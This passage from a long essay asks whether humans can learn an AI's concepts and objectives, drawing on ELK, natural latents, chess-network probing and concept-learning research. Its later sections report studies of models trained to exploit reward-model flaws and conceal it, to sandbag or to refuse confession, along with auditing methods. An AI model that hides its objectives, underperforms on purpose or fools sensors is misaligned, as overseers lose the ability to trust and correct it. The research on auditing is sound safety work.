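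This is a serious difficulty for the learnability test. Suppose an expert learns the machine's scheme well enough to predict the value of any node on unseen cases, and correctly discovers that the system acts to keep node 4,071 high. She now knows its objective in the machine's own terms, and claims 1, 2 and 3 are all true of her. She still can't say whether to approve its next plan, because that depends on whether the diamond is still in the vault when node 4,071 is high, and nothing she has learned connects the two. Christiano and colleagues similarly concluded that when an agent cares about something simple in its own model, even people who have that model may be unable to tell whether its plans are dangerous.

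An expert who has learned the machine's ontology might be able to compare it with her own, as a bilingual speaker compares two languages. Christiano and colleagues take this possibility seriously. They suggest that if aliens who were simulating our universe gave us the code and let us watch it run, we might match the code to everyday life in a few years, even if we would have needed tens of thousands to discover it ourselves. The right correspondence might "click into place". But they ask how the expert would recognise that a correspondence is right, since a wrong one could also fit every case she can check. The idea is most convincing when the machine's units are finer than ours, since students who learn that a table is made of atoms can still recognise the table.

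The grandmasters never faced this difficulty because they and AlphaZero used the same board and rules and counted the same final positions as wins. Even when one of AlphaZero's concepts was strange, a player could see whether it had helped to win the game.

### Goals that depend on an ontology

The same difficulty can arise within a single agent. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum ontology that makes no reference to atoms, its goal no longer determines which states are good. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. Defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs would avoid the crisis, because the inputs remain defined when its ontology changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because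 the designers want changes in the world, and the agent might manipulate its inputs instead.

His solution is to translate the new states into old ones. If *U* assigns a utility to each state of the old ontology, and φ turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, the agent can value a new state *s* at the expected value of *U* under φ(*s*). To find φ, he looks for maps in both directions that let each model simulate the other. Translating a state, predicting the effect of an action in the other model and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting directly in the original model. The two models should also predict similar sensory inputs.

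He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four locations, then discovers that it has five. The best map from ten runs of his program matched each new end to the corresponding old end, the new second location to the old second, the new fourth to the old third, and the new middle location to the old second or third with a probability of about one half each. The translated goal is to stand at the new right-hand end, as one would expect.

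The method can't always settle what an old goal means in a new ontology. If the agent had wanted to stand at the third location of four, the same map would give the five new locations utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. The old goal could have meant "one step from the right-hand end" or "two steps from the left-hand end". These were the same place in the old corridor but are different places in the new one, so the change of ontology has created a separating case for the agent's own goal. The map gives the first reading more utility, but nothing in the old ontology made that reading the right one.

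De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies, and Christiano and colleagues think it is vulnerable to the same kind of counterexample as their own proposals. De Blanc's notation is still useful for stating what an overseer needs. Let *U* now stand for what people value, φ for the translation from machine states to human ones, and *W* for the machine's objective, defined over its own states. An expert who has learned *W* perfectly can list the states it ranks highest, but she must also know φ to judge whether people would value them.

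In some cases no correct φ may exist. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that human values are functions of latent variables, which people infer rather than observe directly, such as trees or the happiness of strangers. People want these things to actually be a certain way, not just to believe that they are. But if someone values the happiness of ghosts and there are none, an AI can't make them happy, and it couldn't learn what would count as doing so from a better model of the world. The pointers problem is to find what in the world, or in another model, corresponds to a person's latent variables, if anything does.

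He thinks an AI that tries to serve human values faces a dilemma, because planning with the human's model may give poor predictions, while the AI's own model may not define the things people value. Asking people to rank its proposed actions would not avoid the problem, because the actions may not fit into their model. A premodern thinker asked to approve a programme of genetic engineering would have lacked the concepts to consider it. Asking people to rank pictures of possible worlds may be worse. If someone gives a low rank to worlds where the news shows mass graves, but fails to notice the graves that the pictures leave out, the AI could learn that she wants killings kept out of the news. It would then be repeating the human simulator's mistake by learning what people would think of a world based on what they are shown of it.

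### The case for shared concepts

Different minds may divide up the world more similarly than all this suggests. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, also by Wentworth, proposes that many kinds of mind will learn roughly the concepts that people use, because of how the world is structured. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but anyone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs only the gear's angle of rotation. The hypothesis is that most physical systems allow such short summaries of the information relevant far away, that human concepts are these summaries, and that a wide variety of minds converge on them. Wentworth presented it as an empirical hypothesis that nobody yet had the tools to test.

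A reader commenting on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that abstractions can be useful without being unique. People and machines would arrive at the same concepts only if the useful abstractions were unique, and the existence of competing scientific schools seems to be evidence against that.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a translation must exist. Suppose that two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations *X*₁ and *X*₂, and that each explains the connection between them with a latent variable. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

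*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) *P*(*X*₂ | Λ)

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

The first condition, mediation, means that Λ accounts for everything the two observations have in common. The second, redundancy, means that we can work out Λ from either observation alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Two distant portions of the gas have the same temperature, and once we know it, we can learn nothing more about one portion from the details of the other.

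If Λ is natural, then Bob's variable determines it, however he models the world, because his variable must account for everything *X*₁ and *X*₂ share, including Λ. Bob could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his variable, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if *X*₁ and *X*₂ each determine Λ.

This answers the fear that a machine's model might contain none of our concepts. If "diamond" is a natural latent, every model that meets the theorem's conditions determines where the diamond is. But the theorem doesn't show how to find the translation or how complicated it is. It also allows small errors on average, which matters in the vault. Suppose the diamond is missing in one in a thousand of the cases where the footage shows it in place. The footage then leaves only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the diamond, compared with one bit for a fair coin, so redundancy very nearly holds for the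 footage. Yet a model that used the footage as its variable would be wrong every time the diamond was missing but the footage showed it in place.

The guarantee also covers only Alice's natural concepts, not everything Bob might care about. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of a thousand. Anyone who knows the bias can almost always predict which side will be in the majority, but knowing the majority doesn't reveal the bias. If a machine tracks the bias and its objective is a bias of 0.9 toward heads, a person who has only the concept of a majority will understand that the objective favors heads but see no difference between a bias of 0.6 and one of 0.9, although that difference may matter a great deal to the objective.

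### Human concepts inside chess networks

AlphaZero provides some of the best evidence that concepts converge, because it learned without seeing a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked inside its network for ideas that people already have. Their concepts were functions that compute a number from a position, such as whether a player has both bishops or how safe the king is. Many came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and the researchers wrote 116 themselves. For each concept and each layer, they trained a linear probe

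*g*(*z*) = *w* · *z* + *b*

to predict the concept's value from the activations *z*, leaving the network unchanged. (For yes-or-no concepts, they passed the result through a function that turns it into a probability.) They then scored the probe on new positions.

Probes could recover many of the concepts at least in part. They did badly on the raw input and on an untrained network, so AlphaZero's training must have made the information easier to extract. Accuracy usually rose until about the tenth of the network's 20 blocks, then levelled off. Mini (2022), in *[ASoT] Natural abstractions and AlphaZero* took the results as evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, noting that the researchers had also approximately recovered the pieces' textbook values. Mini conceded that chess is something of a toy example. The rules already divide the world into kings, pawns and squares, so AlphaZero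 had much less freedom to invent an ontology than a system that learns from video.

The match with human concepts was also incomplete. As AlphaZero became stronger, its representation of threats first came to resemble Stockfish's and then diverged from it. Late in training, Stockfish's material score also became harder to predict from AlphaZero's later layers. McGrath and colleagues say that the later blocks may be used to choose moves or to compute features that were not on the researchers' list. One would look among such features for the unfamiliar concepts that Schut and colleagues taught the grandmasters.

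*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* reports a much sharper decline in the searchless network mentioned earlier as weak at Chess960. The researchers probed four of its 18 layers for six concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to dislodge). Probe accuracy reached about 85% in the early layers but was typically 50–65% by layer 15. If half the test positions contained the concept, guessing would score 50%.

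They also had experts label 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on these in every comparison. For knight outposts, one method's score fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. The researchers describe the overall drop as 10–20%, but the drops in their table range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and average about 7.6.

They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its thinking becomes more alien as it becomes more capable. The Chess960 results give some support to the first claim, though with so few positions the probes may also have learned details specific to ordinary chess. The second claim goes well beyond the evidence, because the layers all belong to one network of one strength. Concepts like "knight outpost" may be less readable by layer 15 because the network is preparing its move and no longer needs them. AlphaZero's concepts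 mostly stayed readable in its later layers, so this decline doesn't occur in every chess network.

### When familiar concepts conflict

A mismatch may also show up as a conflict among concepts that people already trust. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) imagine a flatworlder who navigates by her distances from the North and South Poles. She expects one distance to rise as the other falls. If she dives into the ocean of a round Earth, both can shrink at once, and she can't make sense of this without the concept of depth.

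To detect a missing concept of this kind, they compare the directions in a network's activations that represent two known concepts with a third direction learned without labels. The three are called frustrated if the known concepts oppose each other but have the same relation to the third, or if they go together but have opposite relations to it. Depth meets the first condition because greater depth shortens both distances. Over 50 simulations, the frustration score was higher on a round Earth than on a flat one (*p* = 0.005), provided that they gave more weight to directions that affected the network's answer to the task. A version based on ordinary geometric similarity didn't distinguish the two worlds (*p* = 0.12). In language and vision tasks, adding the missing concept to an interpretable model changed how its known concepts were related.

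This is promising for an overseer, because she could use it to detect that her ontology lacks something before she knows what is missing. But the method needs a task with known answers, and it represents concepts as straight directions. It also works best for a mild form of mismatch, in which adding one new concept fixes the problem. The flatworlder can learn about depth and keep both of her poles, but a messy scheme might contain no single concept that would help if added.

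### What a probe can show

A successful linear probe shows that a simple calculation can recover a concept from a layer's activations, but not that the network uses the concept. McGrath and colleagues say their method reveals correlation, not causation. An experimenter could investigate causation by altering the activations along the probe's direction and seeing whether the program's moves change.

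A probe's failure is even harder to interpret, because the concept may be present in a form that a linear probe can't read, or the label may be wrong. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe disagreed most with Stockfish's score. In all 12 of those where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's basic score does not count captures available on the next move, because the program's search handles them. Most chess players would agree with AlphaZero here, so a poor match with a labelled concept does not always mean that the machine's thinking is alien.

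Probes of this kind also find only what researchers thought to look for. *Asking without Telling* (2020) describes a method for finding a model's own categories without specifying them in advance, and applies it to two early language models, BERT and ELMo. Some of the categories matched familiar ones, such as whether a name refers to a person, while others reflected distinctions missing from the standard labels, such as between large and small numbers. Such a method can reveal a difference in ontology, but someone still has to work out what the unfamiliar categories mean.

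This is easier in chess because a program can compute the correct label for every position, whereas nobody can do that for the diamond. A probe trained on human labels might find the predictor's representation of the diamond or its representation of what people would believe about the diamond, and the two agree wherever people can check. Even a perfect diamond probe would show only that the system keeps track of the diamond, which a system trying to steal it would also do.

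## Concepts that no human can learn

A new word or a better probe may help people learn some of a machine's concepts, but there may be others that they could never learn with any help. Claim 5 was that if no expert can learn an objective, nobody has understood it. Whether that is true depends on what "can't learn" means, and it can describe at least four situations.

People might be unable to learn an AI's concept for several reasons. The concept could be beyond human minds in principle, as mortgages are beyond dogs. It could be too complex for working memory, like a tax rule with a thousand conditions. It could take longer to teach than the time available, as Hungarian would for a diplomat who leaves on Friday. Or the teaching method could be the only obstacle, as when a boy fails to learn to swim from a book but learns in a week at the pool.

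### What a failed lesson shows

When people fail to learn a concept in an experiment, the result directly supports only the last of these possibilities. One experiment by Muggleton and colleagues shows how misleading a failure can be. They gave 22 students facts about made-up chemicals, with examples of pairs that did and didn't have a certain relation, and asked for the rule. The students had a good background in logic and in Prolog, the programming language used in the test. Thirteen tried to write a rule, and one got it right. On new questions, the other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7.

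The same 21 students then read the rules that a machine had learned from the examples, and their average score rose to 5.24. Practice doesn't explain most of this rise, because another group that read the rules without first trying to find them averaged 4.33. The concept was the relation of grandparent to grandchild, with chemicals in place of family members. An experimenter who had stopped after the first test might have reported that trained people can't learn it.

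The order of lessons matters too. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught people with no programming background to sort fruit by weight using a balance. Some first learned to merge two rows already in order, and others started with the harder task of sorting. Those who began with merging understood more, and some rediscovered the strategy of splitting a problem into smaller ones and combining the results.

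A lesson can fail because the examples are in a sort of code. In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) trained one neural network to teach another by choosing examples. In one task, the teacher had to convey a rectangle by giving two points. When the researchers trained both networks together, the student recovered the rectangle from points that had no obvious connection with it. When they trained the student first, on random points inside rectangles, and then trained the teacher to suit that student, the teacher learned to give points near opposite corners.

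The same happened with concepts such as "red". A sensible teacher shows two pictures that have nothing in common except their colour. The separately trained teacher chose examples like this 87% of the time, and the jointly trained teacher never did. People who saw the separately trained teacher's examples classified new pictures correctly 76% of the time, compared with 71% for people who saw random examples. Nobody tested the jointly trained teacher's coded examples on people, but a person would probably have learned nothing from them and might have thought the concept very strange.

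Good examples don't always help much either. In another task, the concept was a set of lines whose lengths clustered around two values. People who studied the teacher's examples got the whole concept right only 18% of the time, compared with 8% for people who studied random examples. Milli and colleagues think many of them assumed the lengths clustered around a single value. A different lesson might have corrected that assumption.

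Claim 5 is false if "no expert can learn it" means only that the experts who tried have failed. To show that a concept is unlearnable for people in a stronger sense, an experimenter would need to find that learners fail with many kinds of lesson, and to explain what they lack.

### Concepts closed to human minds

The strongest sense in which a concept can be unlearnable is usually called "cognitive closure", after the philosopher Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property. Monkeys can't grasp what an electron is, for example, but electrons are still real.

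Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that there may be things that our minds can't conceive of. He starts from the premise that some people can't acquire concepts that others have. For example, someone whose mind never develops beyond that of a nine-year-old won't understand general relativity. Nagel argues that everyone could have been like that, and relativity would still have been true although nobody could have conceived of it. He adds that nothing guarantees that ordinary adults are at the top of the scale. There could be beings whose understanding exceeds ours as ours exceeds a nine-year-old's, and what only they could grasp would be true even if no such beings existed.

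The third premise is the weak point, because adults may differ from nine-year-olds in kind. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that can be understood, given enough time and memory. A person with unlimited paper can carry out any computation a machine can. But she could work through every step of AlphaZero's calculation and still not know why it moved its queen to c1, so Deutsch also has to assume that people can always find the explanation.

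McGinn tried to go further than Nagel and identify a property to which we are closed. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Some natural property of the brain explains how it produces consciousness.
2. Introspection acquaints us with conscious states but not with their dependence on the brain.
3. Observing the brain acquaints us only with things in space, and the concepts we introduce to explain what we observe are of the same general kind.
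4. We have no other way of forming a concept of the property, so it is closed to us.

Premise 3 is doubtful, since physicists have introduced concepts such as quantum spin that resemble nothing anyone has observed. But McGinn's method is still useful. To show that a concept is closed, he lists the routes by which people could reach it and argues that each fails. Nobody seems to have done this for any concept in an AI system, and it would be harder there, because researchers can read and alter every number in a network and then run the network again.

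Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) contains the best-known argument against the idea that there are concepts no human can learn. Davidson denied that we can make sense of a scheme of concepts wholly different from ours.

1. Creatures with a conceptual scheme have a language, and two schemes differ only if nobody can translate one language into the other.
2. A language expresses a scheme because it organises the world or fits the evidence. If it organises the same objects that we talk about, we can begin to translate it. If it fits all the evidence, its sentences are largely true.
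3. We have no grasp of truth in a language apart from translation. To say when the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true, we have to use a sentence of our own, such as "snow is white".
4. We therefore can't make sense of a language that is largely true but wholly untranslatable.

He added that translators can recognize a partial failure of translation only against a background of agreement. They have to assume that the speakers are right about most things, or they could never work out what any of the words mean.

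Nagel replied that one of the nine-year-olds could use Davidson's argument to conclude, wrongly, that there are no concepts beyond theirs. Davidson could answer that we can describe the children's world only because our language includes everything they can express, and that we have no such view of our own position. That is fair, but a limit on what we can describe hardly shows that nothing else exists.

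The two positions conflict less than they seem to when applied to a particular objective. Davidson argues against a conceptual scheme that is foreign throughout, while Nagel and McGinn need only some concepts to be beyond us. We could interpret most of what a machine does and still lack the concept needed to grasp its objective. Claim 5 would then be true almost by definition in one sense of understanding, where to understand the objective is to represent the same thing as the system does. An overseer might still know important facts about the objective, just as someone blind from birth can know that ripe tomatoes are red, that a red light means stop, and which instrument distinguishes red from green.

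### Rules too long to keep in mind

There is much better evidence that complexity makes concepts hard to learn. *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) studied concepts built from yes-or-no features with "and", "or" and "not". A concept's Boolean complexity is the number of times features appear in the shortest formula for it. "Large and dark, or large and pale" reduces to "large", so its complexity is 1. "Large and dark, or small and pale" can't be shortened, so its complexity is 4.

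He showed people pictures of imaginary amoebas that differed in the number, size, shape and shading of their nuclei. Members of a species appeared in the upper half of the screen and non-members in the lower half. People studied the display for ten seconds for the simplest families of concept, and longer for others, then sorted the amoebas from memory. Across 41 types of concept, accuracy fell as Boolean complexity rose. People also did better when the species was the smaller of the two groups. Together, these two factors explained about half of the variation in performance.

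Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called the result important but noted that it covers a restricted domain. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, obtained a similar result for categories defined by two dimensions, using the length of a category's shortest description. *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* points out that most theories of the time held that people store individual examples instead of looking for the simplest rule. If people sometimes store examples, they could memorize a small complex category, but they would have no rule to apply to new cases.

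A concept's complexity depends on the vocabulary used to describe it. The shortest formula for the hardest of Feldman's concepts with three features and four members contains ten mentions of features. In ordinary words, the concept is "an even number of the three features are present", which is easy for anyone who can count. A theorem in the study of circuits implies that with ten features the formula needs at least 100 mentions, while the counting rule stays just as short. This gives some support to Hewitt and colleagues' proposal to invent words for machine concepts, since one suitable new idea could make a hopeless concept easy.

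But the new word needs a pattern to name. Ten yes-or-no features allow 2¹⁰²⁴ different concepts, and there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ descriptions of 1,000 bits or less. So in any language fixed beforehand, fewer than one in eight million of these concepts can have a description that short. The concepts a network learns are surely not a random sample, because training favours features that recur. Still, they may not all become simple once someone finds the right word.

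A rule that can be stated doesn't always make a useful lesson. Ai's experiments used a game in which players occupy territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource, so the game has the same structure as noughts and crosses. A program learned rules for winning, and the researchers turned them into explanations for some of the players. One rule for winning in two moves is to make a move that gives the player two pairs and leaves her opponent none. A pair is two of the three places in a winning line, with the third still empty. A player who follows this rule doesn't have to consider every reply her opponent could make.

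The "cognitive window" is the range within which such an explanation can help, and it has two limits. One concerns how many theories a learner might have to consider. If the machine builds its rules from *m* templates and *p* predicates, with at most *j* conditions per rule, and everyone in a group of learners can take in *n* rules, the limit for that group is

*B* = *m*ⁿ *p*⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ.

With four templates, three predicates and two conditions per rule, each additional rule multiplies the number of possible theories by 4 × 3³ = 108. Ai conjectures that an explanation is harmful when the theory comes from a space larger than *B*.

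The other limit is on how much work it takes to use the theory. The measure adds up the symbols a player has to handle, so a noughts-and-crosses board counts as 10, one for the board and one for each square. An explanation brings no benefit if applying it takes at least as much work as solving the problem with the bare minimum of knowledge. The rule about pairs helps because it saves the player a search.

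This would explain why some players did worse after a lesson than players who taught themselves. But the limits apply to one group after brief study, and the researchers judged whether a theory was too large partly by whether participants could recall all of it. A longer lesson might bring the same strategy within those limits.

Tools and teams also change the limits. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) says that a rule joining a thousand conditions with "and" could be well defined even though no human could meaningfully process it. A clerk with a checklist could still apply the rule correctly, and ten clerks could do so faster. They could predict the machine's verdicts, which is one kind of understanding, even if none of them saw what the conditions had in common.

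A group can also hold knowledge that none of its members has. King describes how Don Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation, through separate bodies of research on blood viscosity. No publication had connected the two, and nobody can read all the relevant papers. One person could understand the connection once Swanson had made it, but some results that a team or a computer produces are too complex for any one person to understand.

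Barbiero and colleagues also propose to avoid the difficulty by design, building models that combine only concepts whose meaning the user shares, in ways the user can follow. They report that language models built on their principles match equivalent opaque ones, and conclude that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from how models are designed. If that holds for much larger systems, developers could avoid many concepts that are too complex for people. The approach wouldn't help someone overseeing a system already trained in the ordinary way. It also requires the model and the user to agree on what each concept means, and a learnability test is one way people would try to check that.

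### When teaching costs more than training

A concept may be simple enough for people to learn and still take too long to teach. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", by Christiano and colleagues, argues this under the heading "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters in whatever direction improves its predictions, whether or not the result makes sense to anyone. "Science" here means every ordinary way in which people improve their picture of the world, from reading a book to running an experiment, and each step has to make sense to the people taking it.

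Even if AI assistants honestly help people learn as much as possible about what a more powerful system knows, there is no reason to expect that reaching the same knowledge this way will take the same amount of computation as training the system. Either could take more, depending on the subject. A future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The assistants needed to teach people everything a system knows might therefore require far more computation than the system itself.

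This matters because Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only a little more computation than training alone. Suppose training takes 100 units of computation, the developers can use another 5 on explanation, and a full explanation would take 1,000. People will have the best picture of the world that 5 units can produce. A reporter that answers from this picture will pass every check they can make, just as the direct translator would. But the system might tamper with a camera by using a fact about transistors that isn't in the picture, and the reporter's answers would wrongly indicate that nothing had happened.

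The argument establishes only a possibility. The report looks for methods that work in the worst case, so even an unlikely example counts against a proposal if it is coherent. Nobody has measured how much work it would take to explain everything a large model knows. Studying a finished model could also take less work than discovering what it knows from scratch, as the report acknowledges.

An overseer wouldn't need the whole explanation, only enough to know whether the diamond is in the vault, and most of what the system knows about transistors is irrelevant to that. But she can't tell beforehand which facts the system will use. If she has to approve a plan this week and learning what it depends on would take three years, she won't understand it in time to decide. That gives claim 5 some practical force, but the claim would then be about her deadline and could become false as teaching got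 faster.

### What machines can learn from one another

A network can sometimes learn from examples in which people see nothing of interest. Ilyas and colleagues demonstrated this with photographs in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They treat a feature as a function *f* that assigns a number to an image *x*. If the label *y* is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, the feature is useful when

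E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0,

that is, when its sign tends to agree with the label. It is robust if this remains true after someone makes the most damaging small change δ to each image:

E[min_δ *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] > 0.

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. It helps predict the label, but a change too small for people to notice can make it indicate the wrong one.

The researchers took photographs from a standard collection with ten classes, such as dogs and ships. They altered each one slightly so that a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labeled it with that class. To a person, the results looked like ordinary photographs with mostly wrong labels. They trained a new network on only these photographs and tested it on unaltered ones with the right labels. It was correct 63.3% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. The new network had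 therefore learned something true about the classes from examples that would have taught a person nothing, or something false.

People may have some sensitivity to such patterns. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) asked people which of two slightly altered pictures looked more like, for instance, a cat. People chose the one altered towards that class somewhat more often than chance would predict. This falls far short of learning the feature, but nobody seems to have given people months of practice at it.

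Cloud, Le and colleagues reported a stranger case in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a language model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything but numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. A tendency to give harmful answers could pass between models in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

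The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers don't carry a message about owls that any clever reader could decode. The researchers prove a theorem that helps to explain this, and a simplified version is short. Let the teacher and the student start with the same parameters, and let training move the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ_T. For the inputs used in the lesson, let the matrix *J* record how the outputs change as the parameters change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ_T. If the student takes one small step towards imitating those outputs, its parameters move by about

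Δ_S = η *J*ᵀ*J* Δ_T,

where η is a positive step size. It follows that

Δ_S · Δ_T = η ‖*J*Δ_T‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, even if the training data has nothing to do with what the teacher learned. If the student starts from different parameters than the teacher, its own matrix replaces *J*ᵀ and the product can be negative. The theorem is only part of the explanation, because it covers a single small step and real training takes many.

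People share no parameters with a language model, so they can't learn about the preference for owls from the number lists. But they could easily learn about it if the researchers told them. Even the model failed to pick up the preference when the researchers put the lists in its prompt instead of training it on them. So a machine's ability to learn something from examples that mean nothing to us is weak evidence that we can't learn it.

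These results cast some doubt on how Schut and colleagues chose concepts for the grandmasters. Their test of teachability used an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero as the student and trained it to imitate the finished program. In a similar setup, models can pass on things that no outsider could find in the examples. So a concept may have passed the test because it was easy for an earlier AlphaZero to learn, even if it wasn't easy for a person.

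This comparison is an inference from separate studies, and no experiment appears to have tested it. The finished program had also changed a lot since the checkpoint, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. A general drift towards AlphaZero also wouldn't explain why prototypes taught a concept better than random positions did. A more informative filter would use a student with a different design and a separate training history. If that student could also learn the concept, that would be stronger evidence that the examples themselves conveyed it.

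### The concepts nobody tested

However good the filters were, the grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed them, as about 17.5 in every thousand vectors did. If an improved score counts as learning, players learned eight of the thirteen concepts they studied. Suppose that the same share of all the surviving vectors is learnable, and let *q* be the unknown share of the rejected ones that people could learn. The overall share is then

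0.0175 × 8/13 + 0.9825 × *q*.

Since *q* could be anything from 0 to 1, the overall share could be anywhere from about 1% to about 99%. The grandmasters' success therefore does almost nothing to reduce our uncertainty about how much of AlphaZero people could learn.

Many of the rejected vectors may have been accidents of the search for a sparse vector, with nothing in them to learn. Others may have been real concepts that needed more prototypes or a different student. Rejection therefore doesn't show that a vector holds a deep idea people can't grasp. The researchers had good reasons to filter, since they had only four players and little of their time.

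An experimenter could find out more by including a random sample of rejected vectors in the lessons. World champions might not want to spend time on puzzles that could be meaningless, but a larger group of strong amateurs could try them. If the amateurs learned some of the rejected concepts, the filter would be too strict a guide to what people can learn.

### Simple aims and complicated strategies

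All this concerns the concepts a system uses, but claim 5 is about its objectives. An objective may be simple even when the strategy for achieving it is not. No grandmaster will ever learn everything AlphaZero has learned about chess, but a child who knows the rules can understand that its objective is to win. Experts who can't learn how a system achieves its objective may therefore still understand what the objective is.

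We have some reason to expect an AI's objectives to be simple. People usually write training objectives that they can state, and the goals that Langosco and colleagues' agents learned by mistake were no harder to grasp than the intended ones. But a large system's internal objective might be a long list of tendencies with no common theme. It might also be simple only in terms of the system's own concepts, just as "an even number of features" is simple only to someone who can count. An overseer who lacked those concepts would not recognize the rule and would see only a long list of exceptions.

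Even when an objective is simple in human terms, a person can learn it without knowing whether the system has it. "Get the coin" and "go right" are equally easy to understand, but no one could tell from the training levels which of them the CoinRun agent was pursuing.

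## Tests on systems whose objectives are known

Claim 4 was that the experts' understanding holds in the situations an overseer cares about. Checking this requires an independent way of knowing what the system pursues, not just more puzzles like those the experts have already solved. For most AI systems, there is no such way.

In psychology, a test's criterion validity is how well its results agree with an independent standard. A breathalyser, for example, has good criterion validity if its readings agree with laboratory measurements of alcohol in the same people's blood. The AlphaZero study compared the grandmasters' answers with AlphaZero's moves. This is a reasonable way to test whether the grandmasters could find those moves, but it can't show whether they would have recognised an unfamiliar objective.

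Researchers can create the missing standard by training a model to have an objective they choose and recording that objective. They then test whether people who haven't seen the record can work out the objective.

### A hidden objective and four teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a study led by Anthropic. The objective they planted concerned reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges. They first trained a language model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as a tendency to give recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so.

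To check whether the training had produced an objective rather than a collection of bad habits, the researchers tested the model on flaws it had read about but never practised exploiting. It exploited those too, which an aim of pleasing reward models would explain better than habits learned one by one. The researchers therefore had good grounds for treating that aim as the right answer.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they examined features inside the network, used prompts that got around the model's secrecy, and searched the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed.

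The three successes show that people can identify an objective that a model has learned to hide. But there were only four teams, and those given the weights also got the training data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The training data also included the documents describing the flaws the model exploited, which a team could find by searching well. The teams chose their own tests, too, whereas the grandmasters studied a fixed set of examples. The teams' success therefore supports auditing more than it supports the learnability test.

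Other evidence suggests that conversation alone may not be enough. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests of ability. Auditors with only black-box access, who couldn't look inside the models, failed to identify the sandbaggers, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

### Automated auditors

An AI agent can play the same auditing game repeatedly, starting afresh each time, whereas a human team can play only once because it then knows the answer. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reported that an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the game of Marks and colleagues 13% of the time. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

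That gain is smaller than it may seem, because just four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would have a 43% chance of at least one success. The agents probably made many of the same mistakes, or found the right answer without recognising it as better than the wrong ones. Anthropic also warned that the researchers had developed the agent on the same game they used to test it, so its results there may be unrepresentative.

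Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on conversations that demonstrated it and others on invented documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the copies not to confess, which made 56 models in all.

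The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the target model and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and a language model counted the audit as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour.

| What the agent could use | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Chat and assisted text completion | 58.0% |
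| Chat and assisted sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and any one of these three tools without assistance | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and summaries of automated conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

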